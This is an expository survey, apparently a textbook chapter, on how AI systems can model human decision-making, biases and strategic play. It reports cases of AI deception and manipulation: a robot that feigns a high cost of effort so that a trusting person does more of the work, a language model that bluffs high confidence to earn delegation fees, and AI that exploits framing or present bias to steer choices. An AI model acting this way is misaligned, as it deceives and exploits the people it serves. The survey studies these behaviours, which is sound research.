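Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that expecting to be taught is the riskier assumption. They prove three comparisons for any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. First, a teaching person does at least as well with a teaching-aware robot as with a literal one, because the teaching-aware robot best responds to her. Second, a literal robot does at least as well with a teaching person as with a literal one, provided that teaching the robot is no worse than ignoring it, which doesn't require perfect teaching. Third, a literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a teaching-aware one, because the literal robot best responds to her. The last two comparisons imply that a literal robot with a teaching person never does worse than a teaching-aware robot with a literal person.

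In the block game with b = 0.2 and perfectly rational players, the average payoffs are:

| | Literal robot | Teaching-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Teaching person | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The ranking holds, and the literal robot has the better worst case. But a designer chooses only the robot, so the two robots should be compared with the same kind of person, along each row. Choosing the wrong robot loses 0.4 with either kind of person. For other priors b below one third, the literal robot loses 2b with a teaching person, and the teaching-aware robot loses 1 − 3b with a literal one. At b = 0.3, these losses are 0.6 and 0.1, so wrongly assuming a literal person is the worse mistake. (Above one third, the two robots behave identically.) The theorem therefore doesn't show that a designer should generally prefer the literal robot.

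Milli and Dragan's experimental evidence is harder to dismiss. They used demonstrations from 60 people who crossed a grid of tiles in three colours, where each colour was either safe or dangerous. Half were told only to score points. The other half also earned a bonus based on the score of another person who would learn from their demonstration. Each robot had to infer which colours were safe. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the teaching-aware one, although the difference was not significant.

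Part of the explanation is that people differed. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The teaching-aware robot was still more accurate in this simulation, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

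Giving the robot a more accurate model of its teachers didn't help either. A model that mixed literal and teaching behaviour predicted the demonstrations much better, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. Milli and Dragan give a small example of how this can happen. One model gives a set of nine actions four times the probability that a second model does, but the second gives a higher probability to the true goals behind those actions, 0.148 against 0.125. (The paper prints an extra factor of two thirds in the 0.148 figure, which would reverse the result.) The second model is badly wrong about one action, but only one goal produces that action, so the error doesn't harm the inference. It is more accurate than the first model about an action that either goal could produce.

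Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a teaching-aware robot gives the person more control "regardless of modeling accuracy". The block game partly supports this. The teaching-aware robot always puts its block at the side, so the person can choose the shape by placing hers at the side for A or on top for B. With the literal robot and b below one third, she gets B whatever she does. But the extra control helps only if she knows how to use it. A literal person who wants B will start at the side half the time, and the teaching-aware robot will then build A.

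The reply contains no new evidence about people, so it also leaves Milli and Dragan's data unexplained. However, their experiment scored inferences from finished demonstrations that people had made for another person. The demonstrators could not see a robot misunderstand them and then try a different signal, which is the situation where extra control should matter most.

On this evidence, a literal robot is the better default with people who don't know how it interprets them. The case for a teaching-aware robot is strongest when a literal one would put some goals out of reach and enough people are likely to teach. In the block game, the teaching-aware robot does better only if the share of people who teach exceeds (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is 14 per cent at b = 0.3, 50 per cent at b = 0.2 and 98 per cent at b = 0.01. A designer may be able to raise that share. Milli and Dragan suggest building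 robots that are easier to teach, and in the block game it might be enough to tell the person to start at the side only if she wants shape A.

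## What changes when human errors are systematic?

Random errors cancel out as an AI collects more data, but a bias pushes every choice in the same direction. An AI that mistakes a bias for noise therefore grows more confident of the wrong conclusion the longer it watches. Suppose a person would be better off by 1 at a café than at a doughnut shop, but the smell of doughnuts adds 2 to the shop's appeal when she chooses. With β = 1, she picks the doughnut shop 73 per cent of the time. An AI that doesn't know about the smell compares the hypothesis that she values the café more by 1 with the hypothesis that she values the doughnut shop more by 1. It will typically favour the doughnut shop by about 100 to 1 after ten choices and about 10,000 to 1 after twenty. If the AI assumes a lower β, it still becomes confident of the wrong answer, but more slowly.

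Including the bias in the human model avoids the mistake, provided it is the right bias. It also changes what the AI should do.

### Choosing for the moment

A person with a short planning horizon maximises the reward she expects over the next h steps and ignores everything after that:

$$\max_a\; E\left[\sum_{j=0}^{h-1} r_{t+j}\,\middle|\,a\right]$$

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a user who always succeeds when she does a task herself (h = 1) and decides, task by task, whether to pay an AI to do it instead. Suppose a finished task is worth 10, her own effort costs 4 and the AI charges 1. She should delegate if the AI succeeds more than 70 per cent of the time. If she thinks its success rate is equally likely to be 90 or 40 per cent, her estimate is 65 per cent, so she refuses. Because she learns nothing about the AI by refusing, she refuses every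 time. Trying it once would lose her 0.5 on average, but what she learned would be worth more than that if she had at least two more tasks. An AI that could set its own fee should therefore charge her less than 0.5 for the first task, so that the trial is worthwhile on its own.

Hyperbolic discounting makes a person's preferences reverse as a reward comes closer. A reward R that is t steps away feels worth

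$$\frac{R}{1+kt}$$

where k measures her impatience. Let k = 1, and let a doughnut be worth 6 and a meal at a café two steps beyond the shop be worth 10. Three steps before the shop, the doughnut feels worth 1.5 and the meal 1.67, so she plans to walk past. One step before it, they feel worth 3 and 2.5, and she goes in. Under exponential discounting, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, the ratio between the two never changes and neither does her plan.

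A naive person doesn't foresee the reversal, while a sophisticated one does. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) uses a simpler version in which a person multiplies the effort of any immediate task by b > 1. Suppose b = 2 and a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday or 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday the naive person compares 2 for writing it now with 1.5 for writing it on Friday, so she waits. On Friday she compares 3 with 2.25 and waits again. The sophisticated person knows on Thursday that she would put it off on Friday too, so she compares 2 with 2.25 and writes the report that day.

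An AI could help the naive person here just by telling her what she will do on Friday. That warning would be useless if Friday were the deadline, because even a sophisticated person prefers 1.5 tomorrow to 2 today. The AI would then have to change her options, for example by moving the deadline. Whether self-knowledge helps depends on the goal. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the goal is to finish a task with little effort, a sophisticated person never spends more than b times the minimum, while a naive person's waste can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When the goal is to collect rewards, the naive person always gets at least 1/b of the maximum, but the sophisticated person may get almost none of it.

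### Risk and loss

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a human model based on cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort both rewards and probabilities before they choose. In a slightly simplified form,

$$v(R)=\begin{cases}R^{\alpha} & R\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-R)^{\alpha} & R<0\end{cases}\qquad w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

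An α below 1 makes a doubled reward feel less than twice as large. A λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than equal gains, and a γ below 1 makes the person overweight small probabilities. The person then chooses among options by softmax over the distorted values.

In one experiment, a person and a robot arm stacked cups. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80 per cent of the time, so it averaged 21. People built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. Plain softmax can't predict this at any β, because it never gives the option with the lower average score more than half the choices. A robot using plain softmax kept reaching for the cup the person wanted, while one using the prospect-theory model reached for a different cup. The ten participants finished sooner with the prospect-theory robot.

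Kwon and colleagues scored both models on the same choices they had fitted them to, which favours the model with more parameters. Probability distortion also works against their explanation. With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 (α = 0.88, γ = 0.61), people treat the 20 per cent chance as if it were 26 per cent, which makes the unstable tower the more attractive choice. The preference for the stable tower must come from an α below about 0.81, or from something else.

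Loss aversion also lets an AI influence people's choices by how it words the options. With λ = 2.25 and no other distortion, a person turns down a coin flip that wins 100 or loses 60, because she values it at −17.5. An AI could describe the same outcomes as a choice between a certain 60 and a coin flip for 160 or nothing. She would then value the flip at 80, more than the certain 60, and take it.

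### Missing what the other player knows

In a cursed equilibrium, a concept that Eyster and Rabin introduced in 2005, a person correctly predicts how often the other player takes each action but neglects how those actions depend on what the other player knows. Suppose an AI observes the state of the world θ and takes action b with probability σ(b | θ), which averages σ̄(b) over all states. The person doesn't observe θ, and she values her own action a at

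$$V_\chi(a)=\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\sum_b\bigl[(1-\chi)\,\sigma(b\mid\theta)+\chi\,\bar\sigma(b)\bigr]\,u(a,b,\theta)$$

At χ = 0 she makes the correct inference, and at χ = 1 she ignores the connection entirely.

*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) gives an example that fits an AI with private information. The state is good with probability 3/4, and the AI joins a venture when the state is good and stays out when it is bad. A person who enters gets 1 if the AI is in. If the AI is out, she gets −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad one. Entering is therefore worth 3/4 − 5/4 = −1/2. A fully cursed person knows the AI stays out a quarter of the time but ignores the link between its absence and the bad state. She expects to lose only 2 on average when the AI is out, so she values entering at 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4 and enters. Anyone with χ above 2/3 does the same.

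A cursed person enters however many steps of reasoning she takes, whereas a level-2 person works out when the AI joins and so decides to stay out. An AI whose goal is to help a cursed person therefore can't rely on its absence to warn her, and should show her the state directly.

An AI with opposed interests can profit from the same neglect. In the takeover game, a seller knows a company's value v, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the company is worth 1.5v to the buyer. If the seller accepts a bid, v is on average half the bid, so the company is worth three quarters of what the buyer pays, and she should bid nothing. A fully cursed buyer values the company at 75 whether or not the seller accepts, so she bids 37.5 and loses an average of 9.4 on each purchase. Cohen and Li report that people still make such mistakes when the stakes are high and after moderate experience,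 and that construction managers who bid for a living did no better than students in the laboratory. The mistakes fade only in very experienced bidders, so an AI that deals with the same person for years shouldn't assume a fixed χ.

### Trusting the AI too much

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models unearned trust as a wrong estimate of how badly an AI's decisions fit the user. Her perceived loss from delegating is

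$$r^2E[B^2]+(1-\rho)^2\theta^2$$

where B is the gap between the AI's choice and the one that suits people on average, and θ is the distance between her own tastes and the average. Someone who sees the AI as humanlike has an r below 1, and someone who imagines that it shares her tastes has a ρ above 0. If both squared gaps are 4, an AI that doesn't adapt to her really costs her 8. With r = ρ = 0.5 she expects to lose only 2, so she delegates even if doing the work herself would cost her 5. An AI that earns a fee per task has no reason to correct her, while one that shares her payoff should decline the job or learn her tastes first.

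*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a person who trusts a robot's actions. She doesn't know how heavily the robot's objective penalises work, and she infers this from its behaviour as if the robot were not trying to influence her conclusion. She is a literal reader, as defined in the previous section, but with the roles reversed.

In the paper's example, a robot and a person set a table over two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry at the same time. Both score a point for every plate on the table. Carrying u plates costs the robot 0.2u² and the person 0.25u². If the robot carries two plates each turn, it earns 4 − 1.6 = 2.4 and the person earns 4. If the robot instead brings one plate and stops, the trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it, because an honest robot would stop at one only if its cost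 were more than u²/3. She then brings the next two plates herself, so the robot earns 2.8 and she earns 2.

A strategic person knows that the robot may be pretending. For a robot whose cost is θ_r u², misleading her earns 3 − θ_r and carrying everything earns 4 − 8θ_r, so pretending pays whenever θ_r exceeds 1/7. A single plate is therefore weaker evidence for her than for the trusting person. Whether that protects her depends on what she believed beforehand:

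| | Person starts out very unsure of the robot's cost | Person starts out confident that it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting person | Robot 2.8, person 2 | Robot 2.8, person 2 |
| Strategic person | Robot 2.8, person 2 | Robot 2.4, person 4 |

The robot carries all the plates only for a strategic person who was already fairly sure that it could.

Influencing a trusting person can also benefit her. Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal. The person initially greatly underestimated how much the robot disliked effort. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which led her to take over, and both did better than under the alternatives. In a study with ten people, a robot that briefly unbalanced a pendulum got them to work harder at keeping it upright. The pendulum fell more often and people misjudged the robot's goal, but the extra effort might help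 a patient in rehabilitation.

In the Confidence Game, even a strategic user can't make the AI honest. The AI reports high or low confidence before each task and earns a fee whenever the user delegates. If she expected honest reports, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure, so the AI would lose nothing by bluffing. When Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the AI's role and told it its true chance of success, it reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. A simulated user who took these reports at face value lost 68 per cent of what she would have gained with an honest AI. A user who knew exactly how often the model bluffed would still have lost 71 per cent as much, because the reports no longer gave her the information she needed.

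### An assistant that learns a person's limits

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, treat help for a biased person as a planning problem. The AI proposes each action, and the person either allows it or overrides it at a cost c to herself. She is optimistic about the AI's future help, in that she assumes it will do what she wants from the next step onwards. She therefore overrides action a in state s only if

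$$V(s)-Q(s,a)>c$$

where Q(s, a) is the value she gives to allowing the action and V(s) is the value of the action she thinks best. The AI knows neither c nor her bias. It keeps probabilities for both, updates them after every response and plans with the result.

In one simulation, a driver who discounts hyperbolically has asked an AI to take her to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where she would override the AI and stop. A detour that avoids the shop is two steps longer. If the penalty for overriding is 0.2 or less, she rejects the detour and ends up with a doughnut. Between about 0.2 and 0.4, the AI tries the short route, is overridden, infers her bias and takes the detour from then on. Above 0.4, the AI can drive past the shop because overriding it is no longer worthwhile for her.

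The optimism that makes this steering possible can also hurt her. She judges each proposal as if it were the AI's last departure from her wishes, so she will allow ten proposals that each leave her slightly less than c worse off, and lose almost 10c in total. If she correctly foresaw the rest of the plan, she would override the first proposal.

In *More Than Irrational*, an assistant helps a simulated person who sees a clue about which way to turn later and may forget it at any step. The assistant uses her movements to estimate how quickly she forgets. It can stay silent, remind her of the clue for a small penalty, or tell her where to go for a larger one. It learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful people just before the turn, and give direct instructions to those who would forget a reminder immediately.

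Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider users who tend to reject changes that are hard to check, such as a sweeping rewrite of their code. With a quadratic penalty, a user accepts a change that is worth ΔV to her and lies at distance d from the current version with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\Delta V-\rho d^2)}}$$

where ρ now measures how quickly checking gets harder. Suppose β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a change at distance d is worth d. She accepts half of the changes at distance 2 but only 2 per cent of those at distance 4, so the assistant should offer the smaller change even though the larger one is better. An assistant that leaves out the penalty would conclude from her refusals that she dislikes the larger change. To learn ρ, it does best to propose something at a distance of about 3, which she will reject more than four times in five. A far-sighted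 assistant may therefore make proposals that it expects her to turn down.

All three assistants have interacted only with simulated people whose biases came from the family of models the assistant was using. Real users will have biases the designers didn't think of.

### Correcting a bias or exploiting it

The driver's assistant and the plate-carrying robot each predict how a person will err, then pick the action that uses the error to advance their own objective. A navigation system working for the doughnut shop could use the same estimate of k to route hungry drivers past the shop.

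*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies how someone in charge can steer a biased person by adding or removing options. In its example, Bob counts future effort and rewards at half their value, and his manager Alice wants him to include a thorough evaluation in his project. His quickest route takes 22 units of effort. Alice removes it and adds a link from an easier route to the evaluation. Bob starts on the easier route, expecting it to take 26 units. After the first stage, the link's first step takes 1 unit and the next step of his plan takes 8, so he switches to the link and ends up spending 31. Without his bias, he would have kept to his plan. Alice gets her evaluation, which may well be worth having, but Bob is worse off than if she had left his options alone.

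Even an AI that is wholly on the person's side has to decide what she wants. Forgetting is easy to handle because a reminder gives the person a fact and leaves the decision to her. The driver's case is harder because she wants the vegan meal when she sets out and the doughnut when she smells it. Çelikok and colleagues favour the earlier preference by scoring the trip without discounting. That seems reasonable given that she asked for the vegan restaurant, but it is the designers' judgement, and nothing in her behaviour at the doughnut shop supports it. Kwon and colleagues' robot instead lets people build the tower they prefer and keeps out of their way, although they had been encouraged to maximise points.

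One test is whether the steering would still work on someone who saw it coming. A driver who foresaw the temptation would choose the detour herself, as Evans and colleagues suggest Beth does. If Bob foresaw where the link would lead him, he would never start, because he would count the work at 20.5 and values the reward at only 18. But the result of the test can depend on the day. Suppose an AI offers to move the deadline to Thursday for the person whose report is due by Friday. On Wednesday both days lie in the future, so she compares 1 with 1.5 and accepts. On Thursday she compares 2 with 1.5 and refuses, although she fully understands her bias on both days.

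## Which assumptions best predict how people play each other?

Economists have mostly tested these models on people who play each other for small sums. Some experiments have people repeat one game until their behaviour settles, while others record only their first attempt at a game. In both settings, Nash equilibrium is the worst predictor, and models that allow for noise do much better. It is harder to say which kind of noise people show or how many steps they reason.

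### Two hundred rounds of the same game

In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) had 864 students in Bonn each play one of twelve two-by-two games for 200 rounds, with randomly changing opponents and feedback after every round. In all twelve games, as in the matching pennies game above, the only Nash equilibrium has both players randomising.

Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium and QRE with three models in which errors have other sources. In action-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls seven of her opponents' past moves and best responds to that sample. In the matching pennies game where Row wins 9, one Left among the seven is enough to make Up look better. In equilibrium, Row plays Up 68 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 15 per cent, although neither makes a mistake about the sample they recall. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player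 compares six past payoffs from each of her actions. In impulse balance equilibrium, a player is drawn towards whichever action would have given her a higher payoff last time, with losses counted double, rather than optimising. Her play settles where the pulls in the two directions are equal.

The original ranking put impulse balance first, QRE fourth and Nash last. In a comment, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected some errors in the calculations and found that Nash still fitted worst but the other four models did about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) replied, accepting the corrections but only partly agreeing that the four were tied. In their tests over all the games, both sampling models fitted significantly better than QRE, and QRE did not fit significantly better than any of its three non-Nash rivals. These results are solid evidence against Nash, but they give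 little support to softmax as the right description of the errors.

The twelve games form six pairs, and the two games in a pair differ only by constants added to some of the payoffs. Nash equilibrium and QRE each predict the same play in both games of a pair. In one pair, Nash equilibrium predicts that Column plays Left 91 per cent of the time, but people played Left 69 per cent of the time in one game and 56 per cent in the other. Some of the difference between the two games may be chance, since only six groups played the second.

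Selten and colleagues also object that β has to be fitted after the fact. Brunner and colleagues made four estimates from two-by-two games, and the best-fitting values ranged from 0 to 3.62. Different payoff units could explain part of this range, but not a β of 0, which means random choice in any units.

### First moves in 142 games

First-play experiments may be the better guide to how a person will act when she first meets an AI system, because she has no history with it. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared models across several datasets in *Beyond Equilibrium* (2010). They extended the comparison in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), whose final version appeared in 2017. It pools ten experiments with 142 games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to some of the games and scored it on the others, which prevents a flexible model from scoring best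 just by fitting quirks of the data.

In 82 per cent of the games, at least one person took an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium alone would therefore give the data a probability of zero, so Wright and Leyton-Brown added a chance that people choose at random. The model fit the data best when the chance of a random choice was well over half.

QRE and level-k each predicted better than the other on roughly half of the datasets. Stahl and Wilson's quantal level-k, which combines them, predicted best overall. In this model, people reason at most two steps and respond by softmax at each step. This suggests that noise and limited reasoning are separate features of human play and that a model should include both. Wright and Leyton-Brown then found a simpler combination that predicted slightly better, a quantal cognitive hierarchy with only two parameters,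 β and the average number of steps.

These models are less precise than their scores suggest. The two-parameter model gives a typical choice only about 20 per cent more probability than random guessing does. That advantage compounds over the nearly 1,400 choices in an average test set, so the model makes the whole set of choices about 10¹¹⁰ times as probable as random guessing does.

The fitted values also differ from those that modellers usually assume. Camerer and colleagues suggested an average of about 1.5 steps for the cognitive hierarchy, but Wright and Leyton-Brown put it between 0.70 and 0.76. At that average, nearly half of all players are at level 0, meaning they don't reason about the other player. The share is this high partly because level-0 players are the model's only source of error, so careless strategic players are counted as level 0 too. In quantal level-k, which allows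 for errors separately, the estimated share at level 0 is still 32 per cent.

D'Eon and colleagues found further evidence that people reason about each other. Without an added strategic level, their network predicted people's choices far worse than the earlier, unrestricted network.

### 93,460 choices

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues ran the largest test so far in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025). They generated 1,208 two-by-two games at random, with payoffs from 1 to 50, and treated each as two games, one from each player's side. They recruited 4,900 people online, and 4,673 finished. Those who finished each played 20 different games, each against a new opponent, and saw no results until the end. This gave 93,460 choices in 2,416 games, or about 39 per game.

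Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how often people choose each action, using only the payoffs. They then scored every other model by its completeness, the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the model achieves. If random guessing has a mean squared error of E₀, the network E₁ and the model E, completeness is

$$\frac{E_0-E}{E_0-E_1}$$

They averaged this with the same calculation for R², another measure of fit. A score of 100 per cent therefore means predicting as well as the network, not predicting perfectly. However, the network is probably close to the best accuracy achievable. With 39 choices per game, chance alone produces a squared error of roughly 0.004, and the network's is 0.0073.

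Nash equilibrium scores 22 per cent, and even this is generous. In the supplement to the earlier preprint of the same title, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) gave Nash 24 per cent on the basis of R² alone, which can be high for a model that gets the direction right even when its probabilities are too extreme. Nash's squared error was 0.1625, against 0.0875 for random guessing, so an AI that expected Nash play in these games would have made larger errors than one that gave every action a probability of one half.

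The other models do much better. All the models below include softmax noise and risk aversion. Except at level 1, where a person assumes that the other player chooses at random, they also let her believe that the other player is more or less noisy than she is.

| Steps of reasoning | Completeness, same β in every game | Completeness, β varies by game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 82% | 91% |
| Level 2 | 86% | 96% |
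| Level 3 | 86.5% | 94% |
| QRE | 86% | 95% |

Letting β vary improves every model by about eight to ten points, but the choice between two steps, three steps and QRE makes almost no difference. Letting the mixture of levels also change from game to game raises the score only to 97 per cent. The ranking held when Zhu and colleagues tested the fitted models on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people.

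These data can't settle whether level-k or QRE predicts play better, though, because Zhu and colleagues included only games with an equilibrium in which both players make a definite choice. That excludes games like matching pennies, where the level-k prediction reverses as the number of steps of reasoning rises but the QRE prediction doesn't.

The results count against QRE's assumption that people know how noisy others' choices are. In the level-2 model, the average β is 9.28 for a person's own choices but 1.09 for the choices she expects from the other player. Wright and Leyton-Brown found the same pattern in the older experiments. People may underestimate how reliably others choose, or they may expect some opponents not to think at all, which would look the same in the model.

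### Why β changes from game to game

To estimate how β depends on the game, Zhu and colleagues had a second neural network choose it from the payoffs. They then looked for features of the games that predicted the network's choices. One of their examples shows what can make a game hard. The person's payoff comes first:

| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
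| You choose B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

If the other player chooses at random, A is worth 23.5 on average and B is worth 24.5. To see that B is better by 1, a person has to weigh a gain of 17 in one column against a loss of 15 in the other. If B were better by 1 in both columns, the averages would differ by the same amount, but hardly anyone would mistakenly choose A. Softmax with a fixed β predicts the same error rate in both cases.

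β tends to be lower when the person faces large trade-offs of this kind, when finding the equilibrium takes more steps of reasoning, and when her own payoffs are large and variable. It tends to be higher when one equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoff, as meeting at the wide door does in the sofa problem. In games that the resulting index rates as complex, people also took longer and were less sure of their choices. These correlations are modest, between 0.21 and 0.24, and the features explain only a third of the variation in β.

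The scale of the payoffs may be part of the explanation, along with complexity. Multiplying all of a person's payoffs by ten would increase her largest payoff, the variance of her payoffs and the size of the trade-offs, without making the game harder to understand. If her accuracy hardly changed, the estimated β would have to fall to offset the larger payoffs. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's experiment suggests that this happens, since larger payoffs did not have the effect that QRE predicts.

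On either explanation, an AI shouldn't assume that a person's β stays the same from task to task. Suppose it learns from easy decisions that a person has a β of 3, but on a harder one, where the options differ by 1, her β is only 1. The AI expects her to choose the better option 95 per cent of the time, but she does so 73 per cent of the time. If she makes three such decisions, there is about a one in fifty chance that she will pick the worse option every time. Starting from even odds, the AI will then be about 8,000 to 1 sure that she prefers the worse option, when the correct odds are 20 to 1.

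The same error makes the AI defer to her at the wrong times. In one of the off-switch examples above, the AI should wait for her decision only if her β is above 2. If it learned β from easy decisions, it will also wait on hard ones, where she is more likely than the AI to be wrong. An AI that learned β from hard decisions would make the opposite mistake and override her on easy ones. A designer could avoid both mistakes by estimating β as a function of the task, as Zhu and colleagues do, but their index applies only to two-by-two games.

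### Noise, or something else people want

All the models in this comparison assume that people want only money, apart from an allowance for risk aversion. Under that assumption, giving up 5 cents so that the other player gets 20 more is an error. The feature most strongly associated with a low β was the gap between the largest payoff the person could get and the largest the other player could get. Games with a large gap may be confusing, but they also give a fair-minded person a reason to take less. A helpful AI would need to know which explanation applies, because it should correct confusion but respect a decision to be fair.

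The stakes were also small. Zhu and colleagues paid a bonus of at most 50 cents, based on one of the 20 games, so a choice that was worse by 10 points cost a person half a cent on average. People might think harder about larger sums. All the payoffs were gains, and players could not learn from experience or talk to each other. The results are good evidence about how people approach an unfamiliar choice between two options, but decisions made with an AI assistant often involve many options and a long history.

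### Does a person have a level?

An AI would need little data about a person if it could learn how many steps she reasons in one game (her level) and rely on that in the next. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether this would work, because they studied differences between games, not between people. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested it by estimating the same people's levels in two families of games. They found no correlation between a person's level in one family and her level in the other. Knowing which of two people reasoned more deeply in the first family also didn't help predict which would do so in the second. Levels were fairly stable across games within one family but not within the other.

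An AI can therefore use level-k to forecast what a crowd will do, but it has little reason to assign an individual a fixed level. It would do better to start each new kind of task with a broad prior over the person's level and update it as they play.

### Predicting only which action is favoured

If β and the level both change with the game, a modeller may prefer a less precise prediction. In 2018 the economists Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed M equilibrium, which has no parameters and predicts a set of outcomes rather than a single one. It assumes that people choose an action more often the better they believe it to be, and that they rank their actions in the correct order even if their beliefs are wrong.

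In the matching pennies game where Row wins 9, M equilibrium allows the same outcomes as regular QRE, but it allows players' beliefs to be much less accurate. Row can expect Column to play Left 15 per cent of the time or 95 per cent, because Up is the better choice in both cases.

Selten and Chmura's twelve games offer a rough check of M equilibrium, which allows an average of 18 per cent of all possible outcomes in them. The average observed behaviour falls inside the allowed region in eight games and misses it by a fraction of a percentage point in another. In the remaining three, Column players chose Left between 53 and 59 per cent of the time, although Right would have paid them slightly more.

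A prediction this loose can be enough for an AI that only has to choose its own best move. If it plays Column and knows that Row favours Up, it should play Right, regardless of exactly how often Row plays Up. But inferring what a person wants requires actual probabilities.

### Models that AI systems write

Other researchers use AI systems to model human play. *General Social Agents* (2025) uses a group of language-model agents that imitate people with different styles of strategic reasoning. These agents were the best predictor of people's first play in more games than any rival model, including the cognitive hierarchy. On average, they gave a person's actual choice 1.54 times the probability that unmodified AI agents did. But only 24 per cent of people chose the option that the agents rated most likely, so the forecast for any one person remains uncertain.

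In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for short programs that predict a player's next move in rock-paper-scissors. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The human data came from 411 people, who played 300 rounds against simple bots and made about 129,000 choices in all. The programs predicted play better than the standard models in the comparison.

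The best simple program for predicting human play assumes that people keep a running value for each move and a basic model of what the opponent will do next, and that they update both after every round. Nash equilibrium instead predicts that they choose each move a third of the time, whatever happened in earlier rounds. A model with one β and a fixed level also leaves out learning from the opponent, although people who use an AI system every day have many chances to learn from it. The search selects programs for predictive accuracy and simplicity, so a successful one might not describe how people actually think. But people can read the program, so its assumptions are easier to check than a neural network's.

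## Do people play the same way with an AI?

Nearly all the evidence in the previous section comes from people playing other people. People playing an AI may expect it to reason further than a person would, or they may care less about what it earns than about what a person earns. Either difference would change their choices even if they reasoned in the same way, so a model of human behaviour fitted to games between people could mispredict even their first move.

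### Guessing against two chatbots

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played Nagel's guessing game in groups of three, where the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. Each student guessed once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, for a prize of £3. The average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the chatbots. The share of students who guessed 0, the Nash equilibrium, rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent, and these extra zeros account for about half of the fall in the average.

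In level-k terms, students who guess lower against a chatbot expect it to take more steps of reasoning than a person would. Their explanations partly fit this account. Of the eleven who guessed 0 against the chatbots, six wrote that a chatbot could reason its way to 0. Another four expected the chatbots to cooperate, so that everyone would pick the same number and share the prize.

However, the students faced the chatbots only after they had finished all the games against people, so practice alone could have lowered their guesses. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people was the first task. Without that session, the average guess is only 4.1 points lower against the chatbots, which is not statistically significant. The share of zeros still rises from 5.6 to 16.7 per cent, which is borderline significant. Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that the strongest reasoners were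 the most likely to guess 0 against the chatbots, but they give the size of that group as 12 in one place and 17 in another, so the comparison is unreliable.

The students who guessed 0 greatly overrated the chatbots, which both guessed 50. They still won, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents at 50. If a student guesses 0, the target is 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. Newer models would be harder to beat. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which leading models guessed about 18 in games of this kind, where people average about 37. Only a guess below 18 beats two opponents at 18, so the students' average guess of 23 would lose.

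If the effect is real, the number of steps a person takes depends partly on who she thinks her opponent is. An AI that measured her level in games against people would underestimate how many steps she takes against it.

### What people hear about the AI

People may play differently with an AI because of how it plays or because of what they have heard about it. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated these causes in an auction with 1,395 people. Two players compete for a prize of 100 points by raising their bids in steps of 5. Both pay their final bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize, so they can get trapped into raising their bids. If the leading bid is 100 and yours is 95, stopping loses 95, while bidding 105 and winning loses only 5. The other player then faces the same choice.

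Each pair played 30 rounds. The opponent was a person, an AI trained to imitate people, or an AI trained to favour the moves that had earned people the most. Ferraz and Houf varied the description of the opponent separately from the opponent itself, without lying. Some people, for instance, read that they were equally likely to face a human or an AI trained to play optimally, and a random draw then decided which. Ferraz and Houf could therefore compare people who had read different descriptions but faced the same kind of opponent.

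The median closing price was 56 points when people faced another person and read nothing about the opponent. Reading that the opponent was or might be human raised the price by 7 points, and reading that the opponent might be an optimising machine lowered it by 9. The labels "an AI" and "AI trained to imitate humans" had no detectable effect. These estimates assume that a description has the same effect whoever the opponent really is.

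The students in the guessing game had read that their opponents were "advanced language models", and this description may have affected them more like the optimising label than the plain one. If so, describing the AI as plain software might not have changed their guesses.

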